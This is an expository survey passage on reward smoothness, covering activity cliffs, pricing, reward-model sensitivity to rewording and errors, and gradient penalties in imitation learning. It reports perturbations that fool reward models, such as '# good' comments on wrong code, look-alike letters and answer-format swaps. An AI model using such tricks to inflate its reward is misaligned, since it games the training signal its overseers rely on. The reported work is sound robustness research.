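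Cliffs look far more common when counted by molecule instead of by pair, because a molecule with twenty close neighbors counts as a cliff molecule even if nineteen of them behave as expected. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, collected data on 30 targets and about 35,600 different molecules. They called two molecules similar if their similarity exceeded 90% on any of three measures, and called a similar pair a cliff if the potencies differed by at least a factor of 10. The share of molecules with at least one cliff partner ranged from 7% to 52% across targets.

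Some cliffs are probably measurement errors. When Dablander and colleagues found repeated records of the same molecule, they discarded the molecule if its reported potencies differed by more than an order of magnitude. This happened 174 times for the dopamine receptor and 21 times for factor Xa. Differences between records of the same molecule can only come from the measurements, and an error of the same size between two different molecules would look like a cliff. But they also warn that removing every cliff from the data discards valuable information about which changes to a molecule matter.

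### Predicting potency across a cliff

van Tilborg and colleagues tested 24 machine learning methods on their 30 targets. They put 80% of the molecules for each target into the training set, keeping the share of cliff molecules the same in both sets and making sure that each test molecule had similar molecules in the training set. For methods that use descriptors designed by chemists, the typical error over all test molecules ranged from 0.41 to 1.35 units across methods and targets. On cliff molecules, it ranged from 0.62 to 1.60 units, which corresponds to a factor of between 4 and 40 in potency. The choice of descriptor made more difference than the choice of algorithm, and fingerprints gave the lowest error on average.

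Deep networks that learned their own descriptors did worse on cliff molecules than these simpler methods. Spectral bias may contribute, but the data sets were also small, with 615 to 3,657 molecules per target. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *GraphCliff*, attribute the problem to the small data sets and to the design of graph networks, which pass information between neighboring atoms until the atoms' representations become nearly alike. Their own network, published four years after the benchmark, keeps a separate channel for local detail. On the same 30 targets, its average error was 0.757 on cliff molecules and 0.619 on the others. A support vector machine (a much older method) with fingerprints had errors of 0.751 and 0.629, so the new network was slightly better on ordinary molecules and no better on cliff molecules.

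Kim and colleagues also used several metrics to compare the distance between the two molecules in each cliff pair with their difference in potency, for one target. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.11 for fingerprints, 0.04 and 0.10 for two standard graph networks, and 0.21 for their own network. The correlations were bound to be somewhat weak because all the pairs were similar by definition, but none of these distances predicts the difference in potency well.

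Knowing the measured potency of a similar molecule helps more. Dablander and colleagues tested nine models, which detected few cliffs when the potencies of both molecules in a pair were unknown, but substantially more when the measured potency of one was available.

### Where to change a molecule, and how

*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) examines what can be predicted before any measurements on a new target exist. The preprint uses 25 million matched pairs from 50 targets and separates the question of which site on a molecule is most likely to produce a cliff from the question of which modification to make there.

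The answer to the first question depends on how we measure the size of a change. If a site counts as sensitive when changes there alter potency a lot, a trivial rule that favors sites on small cores ranks the sites almost perfectly. This is because chemists tend to attach larger groups to small cores, and larger changes have larger effects. Cuccarese therefore divides each change in potency by the size of the attached group, which turns the measure into a slope. The trivial rule then does worse than chance. A trained model picks the most cliff-prone site first for 53% of molecules, compared with 27% for random guessing, so a chemist would have to try 2.1 sites on average instead of 3.1.

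The ranking also remains better than random on unfamiliar chemistry. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.839, the model scores 0.910 on held-out targets and 0.913 on the scaffolds (molecular cores) least like those in its training data. Features that describe the three-dimensional surroundings of each site add little, although the preprint emphasizes them. A model given only the number of atoms and rings in the core scores 0.909.

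Predicting which modification will improve potency mostly fails. Cuccarese ranked 11 types of change, such as making a group larger or more electron-withdrawing, by their expected effect on potency. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.27, compared with 0.20 for a model trained on shuffled data. On new scaffolds, the correlation was −0.31, which is worse than random guessing. Cuccarese recommends trying a wide variety of changes at the chosen site rather than relying on one. In the terms used for the cart, a learner can estimate where the reward is likely to be steep, but not which changes will raise it.

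### Building cliffs into reinforcement learning

*Activity cliff-aware reinforcement learning for de novo drug design*, published in the *Journal of Cheminformatics* in 2025, introduces ACARL, which keeps the cliffs in the reward and changes the training. The agent is a small transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its reward is a docking score, a computer estimate of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A string that doesn't describe a valid molecule gets −1, so a single wrong character can also make the reward drop abruptly.

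Before training on the reward, the transformer gives similar molecules similar probabilities, whether or not there is a cliff between them. The researchers argue that such a network will treat cliffs as outliers, because it has trouble making one molecule likely and its near-twin unlikely. ACARL therefore looks for cliffs as it trains. It computes

|f(x) − f(y)| / dist(x, y),

where f is the score and dist is the Tanimoto distance. This is the ratio that defines the Lipschitz constant. A pair counts as a cliff if the ratio exceeds 2 and the scores differ by more than 0.5. At each training step, the agent learns from 128 new molecules, about 20 of the 100 best molecules so far, and about 20 molecules from earlier cliffs.

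ACARL found molecules with better docking scores than the existing methods it was compared with on all three protein targets. In the more informative test, replaying the same number of randomly chosen earlier molecules instead of the cliff molecules gave worse results. Replaying only the better or only the worse side of each cliff also gave worse results, which suggests that the contrast between the two sides is useful. In one example, training increased the difference between the log-probabilities of two cliff molecules from 31 to 162.

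The gains are in docking scores, and no one tested the molecules in a laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that docking differs from how compounds behave in the body, but they chose it because several popular scoring functions for drug design have no cliffs. An agent that does well on those functions has solved a smoother problem than the one chemists face.

Cliffs can also help choose which molecules to test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving hit discovery by integrating activity cliff sensitivity into active learning*, simulated searches for active molecules in libraries of 100,000, with a limit of about 1,000 tests. Their method raises the priority of a molecule that resembles a known inactive one if a second model predicts a cliff between them. With a simple network as the main predictor, the method was behind the best alternative on all three targets after 10 rounds of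 testing, but ahead on all three by 3% to 6% after 16 rounds.

Two further studies report gains from using information about cliffs. *Activity Cliff-Informed Contrastive Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* trains networks to separate the two molecules of a cliff pair in their internal representations, and reports better predictions across 39 data sets. Szostek, Wiśniewski and colleagues (2026), in *De novo design of anticancer 4‑thiazolidinone derivatives*, extract the fragments that distinguish the stronger from the weaker molecule in each cliff pair and use them to build new candidates. Four of their five best candidates came from this procedure and one from a standard approach. However, they ranked the candidates by docking and simulated binding, so the result has the same limitation as ACARL's.

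### Pricing: how averaging creates smoothness

A shop's revenue can drop abruptly when it raises its price slightly. Each customer has a value, which is the highest price they are willing to pay, and buys if the posted price p is no higher than that. If the only customer values the item at 10, the shop earns 9.99 at a price of 9.99 and nothing at a price of 10.01.

Now suppose there are many customers, with values spread evenly from 0 to 20. The share who buy at price p is 1 − p/20, so the average revenue per customer is

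R(p) = p · (1 − p/20).

This curve has no jumps, and its slope stays between -1 and 1. It peaks at p = 10, where the shop earns 5 per customer. At a price of 9 or 11, the shop still earns 4.95. Each customer still either buys or doesn't, but a small price increase now loses only a few customers.

Randomness in the cart's own actions smoothed its expected reward in the same way, but made the cart miss the goal more often. Here the variety among customers smooths the revenue, and the shop can still set an exact price. The degree of smoothing depends on how much the customers differ. If their values all lie between 9.9 and 10.1, revenue falls from 9.90 to 0 as the price rises across that range, with a slope of about −50.

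Averaging over customers doesn't remove a jump that many of them share. Suppose a rival sells the same item for 10 and half of the customers know it, so they never pay more than 10. If the most each customer would otherwise pay is spread evenly from 0 to 20, average revenue per customer is 5 at a price of 10 and drops to 2.5 just above it. The best price is 10, exactly where the drop occurs.

### Prices that are safe to round down

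Sellers can learn good prices despite such jumps, because demand normally moves in only one direction. Let D(p) be the share of customers who buy at price p. Lowering the price by h loses no customers, so

R(p − h) = (p − h) · D(p − h) ≥ (p − h) · D(p) ≥ R(p) − h.

Revenue per customer can drop suddenly when the price goes up, but when the price goes down by h, it falls by at most h. This is half of the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, and it is enough for a seller to search a grid of prices. If a shop considers only multiples of 0.10, it has 200 prices to choose from between 0.10 and 20. The best of them earns within 0.10 per customer of what the best possible price in that range would earn, wherever the jumps are.

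Kleinberg and Leighton used this property in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), an early analysis of how sellers can learn which prices to post. If customers' values lie between 0 and 1, testing about K^(1/3) evenly spaced prices keeps the regret over K customers to order K^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent is the same as for a Lipschitz reward in one dimension, even though demand may have any number of jumps. If the values are random and the revenue curve has a single peak where it curves downwards, the regret can be as low as √K, also up to a logarithmic factor.

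The most abrupt case, in which every customer has the same unknown value, is the easiest, with regret that grows only as log log K. The seller starts low and raises the price in small steps, because a price that is too low loses only the difference, while a refusal loses the whole sale. After a refusal, the seller returns to the last accepted price and continues in much smaller steps. For example, once the value is known to within 0.01, steps of 0.0001 lead to at most 100 accepted offers that each lose at most 0.01, plus one refusal that loses at most 1, for a total loss of at most 2. The value is then known to within 0.0001. For a million customers, log log K is about 3, while √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000.

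The same ordering limits how far demand can jump at prices the seller has not tried. If 55% of customers buy at 9 and 45% buy at 11, demand can't drop by more than 10 percentage points at any price in between. The argument fails if customers take a low price as a sign of poor quality, because a price cut can then lose sales.

### The best choice often lies beside a jump

In all three fields, optimization tends to lead towards jumps in the reward, where a learner that assumes smoothness makes its largest errors. The best price is often the highest one that a large group of customers still accepts. A controller with a step cost gains nothing by reducing its error further once it is within tolerance. A very potent molecule may be structurally similar to others that are a hundred times weaker.

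The fields differ in what a learner can use instead of smoothness. An engineer knows where the end stops are, and a seller knows that higher prices don't attract more customers. A chemist can estimate which part of a molecule is sensitive, but has to make and test the variants to find out which is better. Replies to a prompt are more like molecules than prices in this respect.

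## Where reward models for text react too much or too little

A reward model for text can be rougher than the true reward, with a score that changes when the meaning of a reply has not. It can also be smoother than the true reward, giving the same score after a small edit has made the reply wrong.

To illustrate the first error, suppose a reward model scores the reply "Dolphin and shark" to the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean". Rewording the prompt as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and the reply as "Shark and dolphin" gives no reason for a different score, so a large change would be an error.

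*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second error. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised the score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large.

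*Reward Under Attack* (2026) expresses both requirements in terms of how much an edit changes the score. The change should be close to 0 if the edit preserves the reasoning, and well below 0 if the edit introduces a logical error. A limit on the Lipschitz constant can't enforce both. Dividing every score by 10 also divides the constant by 10, but it changes no ranking, so the longer false sentence about the cat would still come first. The important quantity is how much the score changes with the content relative to how much it changes with the wording.

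### When rewording changes the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured the first error in ten reward models that did very well on RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply. Seven were classifiers, which give each reply a number, and three were generative models, which read both replies and pick one.

The researchers altered the test with 28 transformations that should preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking. Some follow a template, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos or speech recognition mistakes, and some apply only to programs or mathematics.

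Wu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better reply comes first. They mostly avoided comparing raw scores because some changes could justify a lower one. Ten quotation marks around a reply are bad style, for example, but they affect both replies equally, so the ranking should survive. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. These are some results for two classifiers and one generative model (the last column), with accuracy before and after each change:

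| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
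| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The paraphrases are the most direct evidence of excess roughness, though a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a few by hand. The look-alike letters are less clear evidence, because a Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin "e" to a reader, but the model receives a different character. The two texts are therefore identical if distance is measured by what a reader sees, but far apart if it is measured on the model's input.

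In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct reply always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong reply always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, scores for correct replies fell and scores for wrong ones rose, so a model can do well on the original test partly by recognizing the format. The classifier with the highest original accuracy also lost its lead on 18 of the 28 transformations, so the original test does not reliably identify the best model.

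Ranking accuracy can hide much of the instability, because both scores in a pair can move a long way in the same direction without changing their order. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed raw scores a lot but hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy can also stay steady when some rankings become wrong and a similar number become right. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test questions, shows the same effect in language models' answers. Swapping in easily confused words left average accuracy almost unchanged on every model, but about fifty answers changed on each.

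The reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B even improved from 71% to 83% when Wu and colleagues added phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompts and replies. This is also instability, because the phrases contain no information about which reply is better.

### Training paraphrases to score alike

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own on conversations that people had rated. The standard version minimizes the squared difference between the predicted score and the human rating s. The regularized version adds a second term:

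(r̂(x, y) − s)² + ω · (r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, ỹ))².

Here r̂ is the reward model, x is the prompt, y is the reply, ỹ is a paraphrase of the reply, and ω sets the strength of the penalty. With ω = 10, the paper's usual value, a gap of 0.3 between the scores of a reply and its paraphrase adds 0.9 to the loss, about as much as an error of 0.95 in predicting the human rating. The penalty applies only between paraphrases, so the score can still change abruptly when the meaning does. A penalty on the reward model's slope in every direction would restrict those changes too.

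The table shows accuracy on the original test before the arrow and on the transformed test after it. Chat Hard contains conversations in which the replies differ subtly.

| Part of the test | Standard model | Regularized model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |

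On Chat, the penalty roughly halved the gap in accuracy between the original and transformed tests, from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Of this 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on the transformed test and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original one. The gap also narrowed on Safety, but only because accuracy fell further on the original test than on the transformed one. A model that guessed at random would have no gap, so a small gap isn't enough to show that a reward model is good.

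The regularized model may have scored lower on the original test because it stopped using shortcuts such as formatting, or because it became less sensitive to real differences. The loss of 4.2 points on Chat Hard is compatible with both explanations.

Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, with the same ratings as the originals, helped less, leaving a loss of 12.2 points on Chat. The explicit penalty also worked on types of changes not used in training, reducing the loss from 15.9 to 8.3 points across all transformations of Chat other than paraphrasing.

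To test whether this improves a language model's output, Wu and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They also trained a language model on replies selected this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used as the judge, preferred the replies obtained with the regularized reward model to those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. It had also written the training paraphrases, so people might have judged differently. Among replies of nearly equal length, those from the regularized model won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three settings. With 100 to 250 comparisons in each setting, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split.

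### Small errors that barely change the score

*RM-Bench* tests the second error more systematically. For its chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct replies and then insert factual errors into them, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several solutions from GPT-4o and kept a right one and a wrong one. Those two solutions can differ throughout, so only the chat questions strictly test how a reward model reacts to an error inserted into a good reply.

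They also produced each reply in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The test therefore includes pairs in which the wrong reply is plainer than the right one, has the same style or is more elaborate. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including these:

| Reward model | Wrong reply plainer | Same style | Wrong reply more elaborate |
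| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (earlier version) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall accuracy. When both replies had the same style, it still ranked the wrong one first in about a quarter of pairs, which is the best estimate here of how often the score reacts too little to a mistake. When the wrong reply was more elaborate, the model did slightly worse than random guessing, because its score responded too weakly to the mistake and too strongly to the style. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, so a bias towards elaborate replies isn't inevitable.

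Apart from spectral bias, a score could also be flat because the reward model can't follow a proof well enough to detect a mistake in it. The Skywork model's average accuracy was 95.7% on safety questions, where one reply typically refuses and the other complies, but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on programming. When the wrong solution was more elaborate than the correct one, its accuracy on mathematics was 28.4%.

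Liu and colleagues also checked whether the test predicts the quality of language models trained with these rewards. Across four reward models and several tasks, they found a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This is suggestive evidence (p = 0.07) that sensitivity to errors matters in training, but it is weaker than the strong correlation they claim in their abstract.

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test that changes the prompt instead of the reply. It pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as one asking for the primary colors in subtractive color models and another asking for those in additive models. Given one prompt, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the matching reply above the other prompt's reply only 53.6% of the time. The human score was 82.8%,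 but it came from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples.

Given one reply, the model picked the matching prompt 49.4% of the time, compared with 81.7% for people. This second result is less surprising, because comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts.

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which make the scores smoother. One replaces words in the training replies with synonyms, and the other averages a reply's score with those of very similar training examples. Together they raised the first figure from 53.6% to 57.3% and the second from 49.4% to 54.1%. Smoothing can therefore slightly improve sensitivity to meaning, perhaps because it removes some of the variation due to wording, but the model still did far worse than people.

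### Training for both properties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models against both errors. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the reward, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites a reply to make it better or worse on one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

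These rewrites supply pairs of similar texts on opposite sides of a jump in reward, which ordinary comparisons mostly lack. Crome relies on the language model to predict where the reward might jump, so it can miss errors that the language model doesn't propose or can't detect.

To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers attach two replies to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Both replies are now equally useless, but they still differ in length, tone and formatting. This avoids having to list all the irrelevant features in advance. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

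−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 1.13 at Δ = 2. (The published training objective subtracts this term, which would push the scores apart, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome raised accuracy on the original RewardBench. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a reward model that compares two replies directly, overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. It rose from 63.6% to 72.3% on Chat Hard and from 85.9% to 94.4% on Reasoning, but fell from 97.9% to 97.5% on Chat. The two studies used different base models and training data, so their results aren't a fair comparison of the methods. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data, did better than Crome on Chat Hard in three of the six combinations of base model and reward model type.

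*reWordBench* had not yet been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators. Crome improved accuracy by up to 9.1 points overall and was best on 21 of 23 transformations. But its accuracy on reworded inputs was still 19.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the original test, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Its advantage over RRM on reworded inputs therefore came mostly from its higher accuracy on the original test.

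Adding any kind of tie the researchers tested, including ties between a reply and its paraphrase, worked better than training on the improved and degraded replies alone. The unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On *reWordBench*, the best ties came from rewriting the worse reply to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, in which case the tie label teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference.

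### Smooth likelihoods are not smooth rewards

One measurement seems to show the opposite. *Entropy-informed Decoding* disturbed the embeddings of prompts and compared the change in the log-likelihood of the continuation with the shift in the next token's probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A straight line fitted to the results has a slope of about 0.04, and 95% of the individual ratios were below about 1.5. A shift of 0.1 in the probabilities therefore typically went with a change of about 0.004 in the log-likelihood, and in 95% of cases with a change of less than about 0.15.

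This is good evidence that the likelihoods are locally smooth, but likelihood measures how expected a text is, not how good it is. The false sentence about Schrödinger's cat may be almost as likely as the true one, even though its true reward is much lower. A reward model can make either error even when the likelihoods are smooth.

The disturbances were also random noise in the embeddings rather than edits to the text. Inserting "not" moves the embeddings in a particular direction that random noise is unlikely to reproduce. With real edits, *perturber* gives examples of correct answers that become wrong after a rewording that a separate model judged equivalent. This can happen even when the probabilities are smooth, because a small shift is enough to change which of two almost equally likely answers comes first.

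### Do the errors persist in 2026?

Newer results on the first error are mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge a robot's behavior against a written description of its task. The researchers reworded the description by replacing words, rearranging the sentence or describing the goal instead of the action. Many general-purpose models for images and text then judged the same behavior differently. Two reward models trained for this job, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were much more stable, and the researchers conclude that size alone is not enough to make a model stable. Some models were accurate on average but still changed their verdict between equivalent descriptions.

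*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a more favorable result for text. Its replies differ in how well they meet a particular user's requirements, and the reward models' preferences persisted when a language model paraphrased every reply. This test also measures ranking accuracy, so it doesn't show how much individual scores changed.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries to correct reward models' overreaction to rewording without retraining them. It detects when a rewording has disturbed the score by using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler features. A detector calibrated on some kinds of rewording also works on others, which suggests that different kinds disturb some of the same features.

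There is less new evidence about the second error. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses *RM-Bench* to check whether reward models overlook subtle differences in content, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved. But the 2024 error rates were measured on much older models, and current reward models may do considerably better.

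## Forcing a learned reward to be smooth

The designer of a learned reward can choose how smooth to make it, even without knowing how smooth the true reward is. Designers usually do this by adding a penalty for steepness to the training loss. The paraphrase penalty for reward models applies only between replies with the same meaning. More general penalties apply wherever the learned reward is steep, whether or not the steepness is an error.

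### How a gradient penalty works

Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert and gets no reward from its environment. In the adversarial version, a neural network called the discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert. The agent's reward is often −log(1 − D), which is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.30 at D = 0.9. The discriminator and the agent train at the same time, so the reward keeps changing as the agent improves.

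A discriminator can overfit badly. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) typically gave it ten expert recordings per task, each with about 50 state-action pairs. In their hardest task, a simulated humanoid robot, each pair consists of 393 numbers. With only about 500 points in such a large space, the discriminator can put a narrow peak on every expert pair and a value near 0 everywhere else. The agent then receives almost no reward unless it happens to land on a peak.

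A gradient penalty discourages these peaks. In the original version, the algorithm draws one pair from the expert and one from the agent, and picks a random point x on the line between them. It then computes the gradient of D with respect to x, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. The discriminator's loss gets an extra term,

ω · (‖∇D(x)‖ − L)²,

averaged over many such points. Here L is the slope that the designer wants, usually 1, and ω is the strength of the penalty. With L = 1 and ω = 10, a slope of 5 adds 160 to the loss and a slope of 1 adds nothing.

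A slope of 0.5 adds 2.5, because the formula also penalizes slopes below L. A one-sided version penalizes only slopes above L. Blondé and colleagues got similar results with both versions, which suggests that the effect comes from penalizing slopes above L.

The penalty acts only near the sampled points, so D can still be steep elsewhere. It also limits the slope of D rather than the slope of the reward. The reward's slope is 1/(1 − D) times that of D, so at D = 0.99 the reward is 100 times as steep.

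Spectral normalization is an alternative that limits the slope over the whole input space. It rescales each layer's weights so that the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most about 1. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so with the usual activation functions it is also at most about 1.

### Does imitation require a smooth reward?

Blondé and colleagues claim that off-policy agents, which also train on stored data from earlier versions of their policy, need a smooth learned reward to perform well. They tested six simulated robots, with five runs for each setup. Without any penalty, the agents collected barely any reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert.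 With the gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's performance. The gradient penalty's advantage was large on every task except the easiest, a double pendulum.

The result didn't hold for on-policy agents, which train only on fresh data. These agents reached peak performance without the penalty, and on two of the five robots they reached it sooner without it. On the humanoid, the penalty still gave the best performance.

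Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents learn values. Their off-policy agent fits its Q-function to a few rewards plus its own estimate of the rewards that follow, so a peak in the reward produces a peak in Q, which the policy then moves toward. An agent that sums rewards over a long run is less affected by any single peak. They support this explanation with a bound on the slope of Q, which resembles the Lipschitz bound on long-term value.

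A much larger study found that enforcing smoothness is not always necessary. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied over 50 design choices, including seven ways of regularizing the discriminator. Spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall, but two standard methods from supervised learning often did as well: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay. Agents achieved excellent results on the easier tasks without explicit regularization, which mattered only on the humanoid and harder tasks.

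The two studies tuned their agents very differently. Orsini and colleagues judged each option by roughly the best result from 13 random configurations of the other settings. They found that the best regularizer depends strongly on the discriminator's learning rate, and that the best rate for the discriminator can be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. They warn that varying one choice while fixing the rest can give misleading results. An unpenalized discriminator may have failed in the smaller study partly because it learned too fast. This is plausible given spectral bias, since a network that trains slowly takes longer to form narrow peaks.

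In a later revision of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother. Dropout at rate q, for example, multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − q. This is a reasonable explanation of why those methods work, but it doesn't explain the good results without any regularizer. It also weakens the claim, because almost every method against overfitting limits the slope to some extent. The gradient penalty therefore looks like a good default for someone who can't run a large search, rather than a necessary condition.

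*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization of the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance, though the paper did not test this rigorously. Applying spectral normalization to the value network made no noticeable difference.

Smoothing also suits imitation learning because the discriminator's reward is a temporary training signal, and nobody needs its exact values after training. A reward model for text has to preserve real differences between replies, so smoothing it can do more damage.

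### Smoothing between reasoning steps

Two methods for language models smooth the scores along a single reply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, work with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Ordinary training pushes each score towards 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. TDRM replaces this label with a target that looks ahead:

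target = reward for this step + γ · (the model's own score for the next step),

cut off below 0 and above 1. If the model's scores change abruptly from one step to the next, the earlier score should move towards the later one.

The published settings weaken this effect. A correct step has a reward of at least 1, so its target is always 1, as in ordinary training. The next step's score can change the target only at an incorrect step. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues mainly use a three-step version, which adds the rewards of the following two steps. In that version, a later mistake can lower the target of a correct step.

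They measure smoothness in two ways. One divides the change in score between neighboring steps by a distance between the model's internal representations of them. Averaged over 1,000 solutions, this ratio fell from 0.333 to 0.274. They call it a local Lipschitz constant, but it is an average, which can fall while the largest ratio rises. They also describe the distance as cosine similarity, which, taken literally, is the opposite of a distance because it is highest when two representations point in the same direction.

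The other measure, the mismatch between a step's score and the value implied by the next step, fell from 0.281 to 0.174. This is closer to a check that training worked, because TDRM trains the model to reduce that mismatch.

TDRM's gains in choosing answers are small. For each of 500 competition problems, the reward model picked one of 1,024 sampled solutions. Accuracy rose from 56.2% with an ordinary process reward model to 58.4% with the one-step version of TDRM, a difference of 11 problems. The three-step version reached 56.8%. With another base model and 128 samples, TDRM scored 43.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 44.4%.

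Zhang and colleagues also trained eight language models on a mixed reward, with a weight of 0.2 on the process reward and 0.8 on a check of the final answer. Each model had a higher average score than when it was trained on the check alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over five benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 47.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from one 30-problem competition, where the model solved 11 problems instead of 7.

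When the TDRM score was the only reward, seven of the eight models did worse than with the check alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.5%, compared with 45.6% when it was trained on an ordinary process reward. The tables don't include an ordinary process reward combined with the check, so the gains from combining the TDRM score with the check may come from scoring steps at all rather than from scoring them smoothly.

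### Smoothing between tokens

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, published in April 2026, applies a related idea to every token. A standard reward model learns only from its score at the last token, so its scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. The new method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to the usual loss on comparisons. If r₀, r₁, …, r_n are the scores after each token, the penalties are

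smoothness: Σ (r_{k−1} − r_k)², and lookahead: Σ (r_k − r_n)².

In both, training treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise training could also reduce the penalty by pulling the final score towards a poor early guess. In the experiments, the final ranking got worse faster when the lookahead penalty could also adjust the final score.

These penalties still allow the score to jump at a real mistake. Suppose that after some opening, 90% of replies continue correctly and end with a score of 5, while 10% continue with an error and end with −5. The best score for the opening is the average, 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. The score then rises by 1 at a correct continuation and falls by 9 at the error. Changing the opening's score can't remove the fall, because both continuations share that opening.

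In a test with the Fibonacci sequence, a reply listed 10 instead of 8. The score from the reward model forced to be smooth dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. An ordinary reward model's scores were erratic throughout.

For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change in reward between neighboring tokens fell from 9.18 to 0.06. Accuracy at picking the better of two replies from only their first halves rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. Accuracy on complete replies hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%.

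Too much smoothing lowered accuracy. With only the smoothness penalty, raising its weight from 0 to 3 lowered accuracy on complete replies from 92.6% to 91.5%, and a weight of 10 lowered it to 87.3%. Accuracy on half replies peaked at a weight of 3. Smooth scores can also be inaccurate. A rival method's scores had an average squared change of only 0.02, but its accuracy on complete replies was 84.4%.

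The main practical benefit is efficiency. The same network can serve as the reward model and as the value function during training, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19% in the version without further value training. A judging model preferred replies from language models trained with the new method 33.7% of the time and with the standard method 34.3% of the time, which is not a significant difference. On a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, the method scored 44.9, slightly above the best comparable method at 43.2, while a much larger model trained on labeled steps scored 78.3.

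With either method, a reply could still earn a high score because of a false peak, and reach that score smoothly.

### Flat policies instead of smooth rewards

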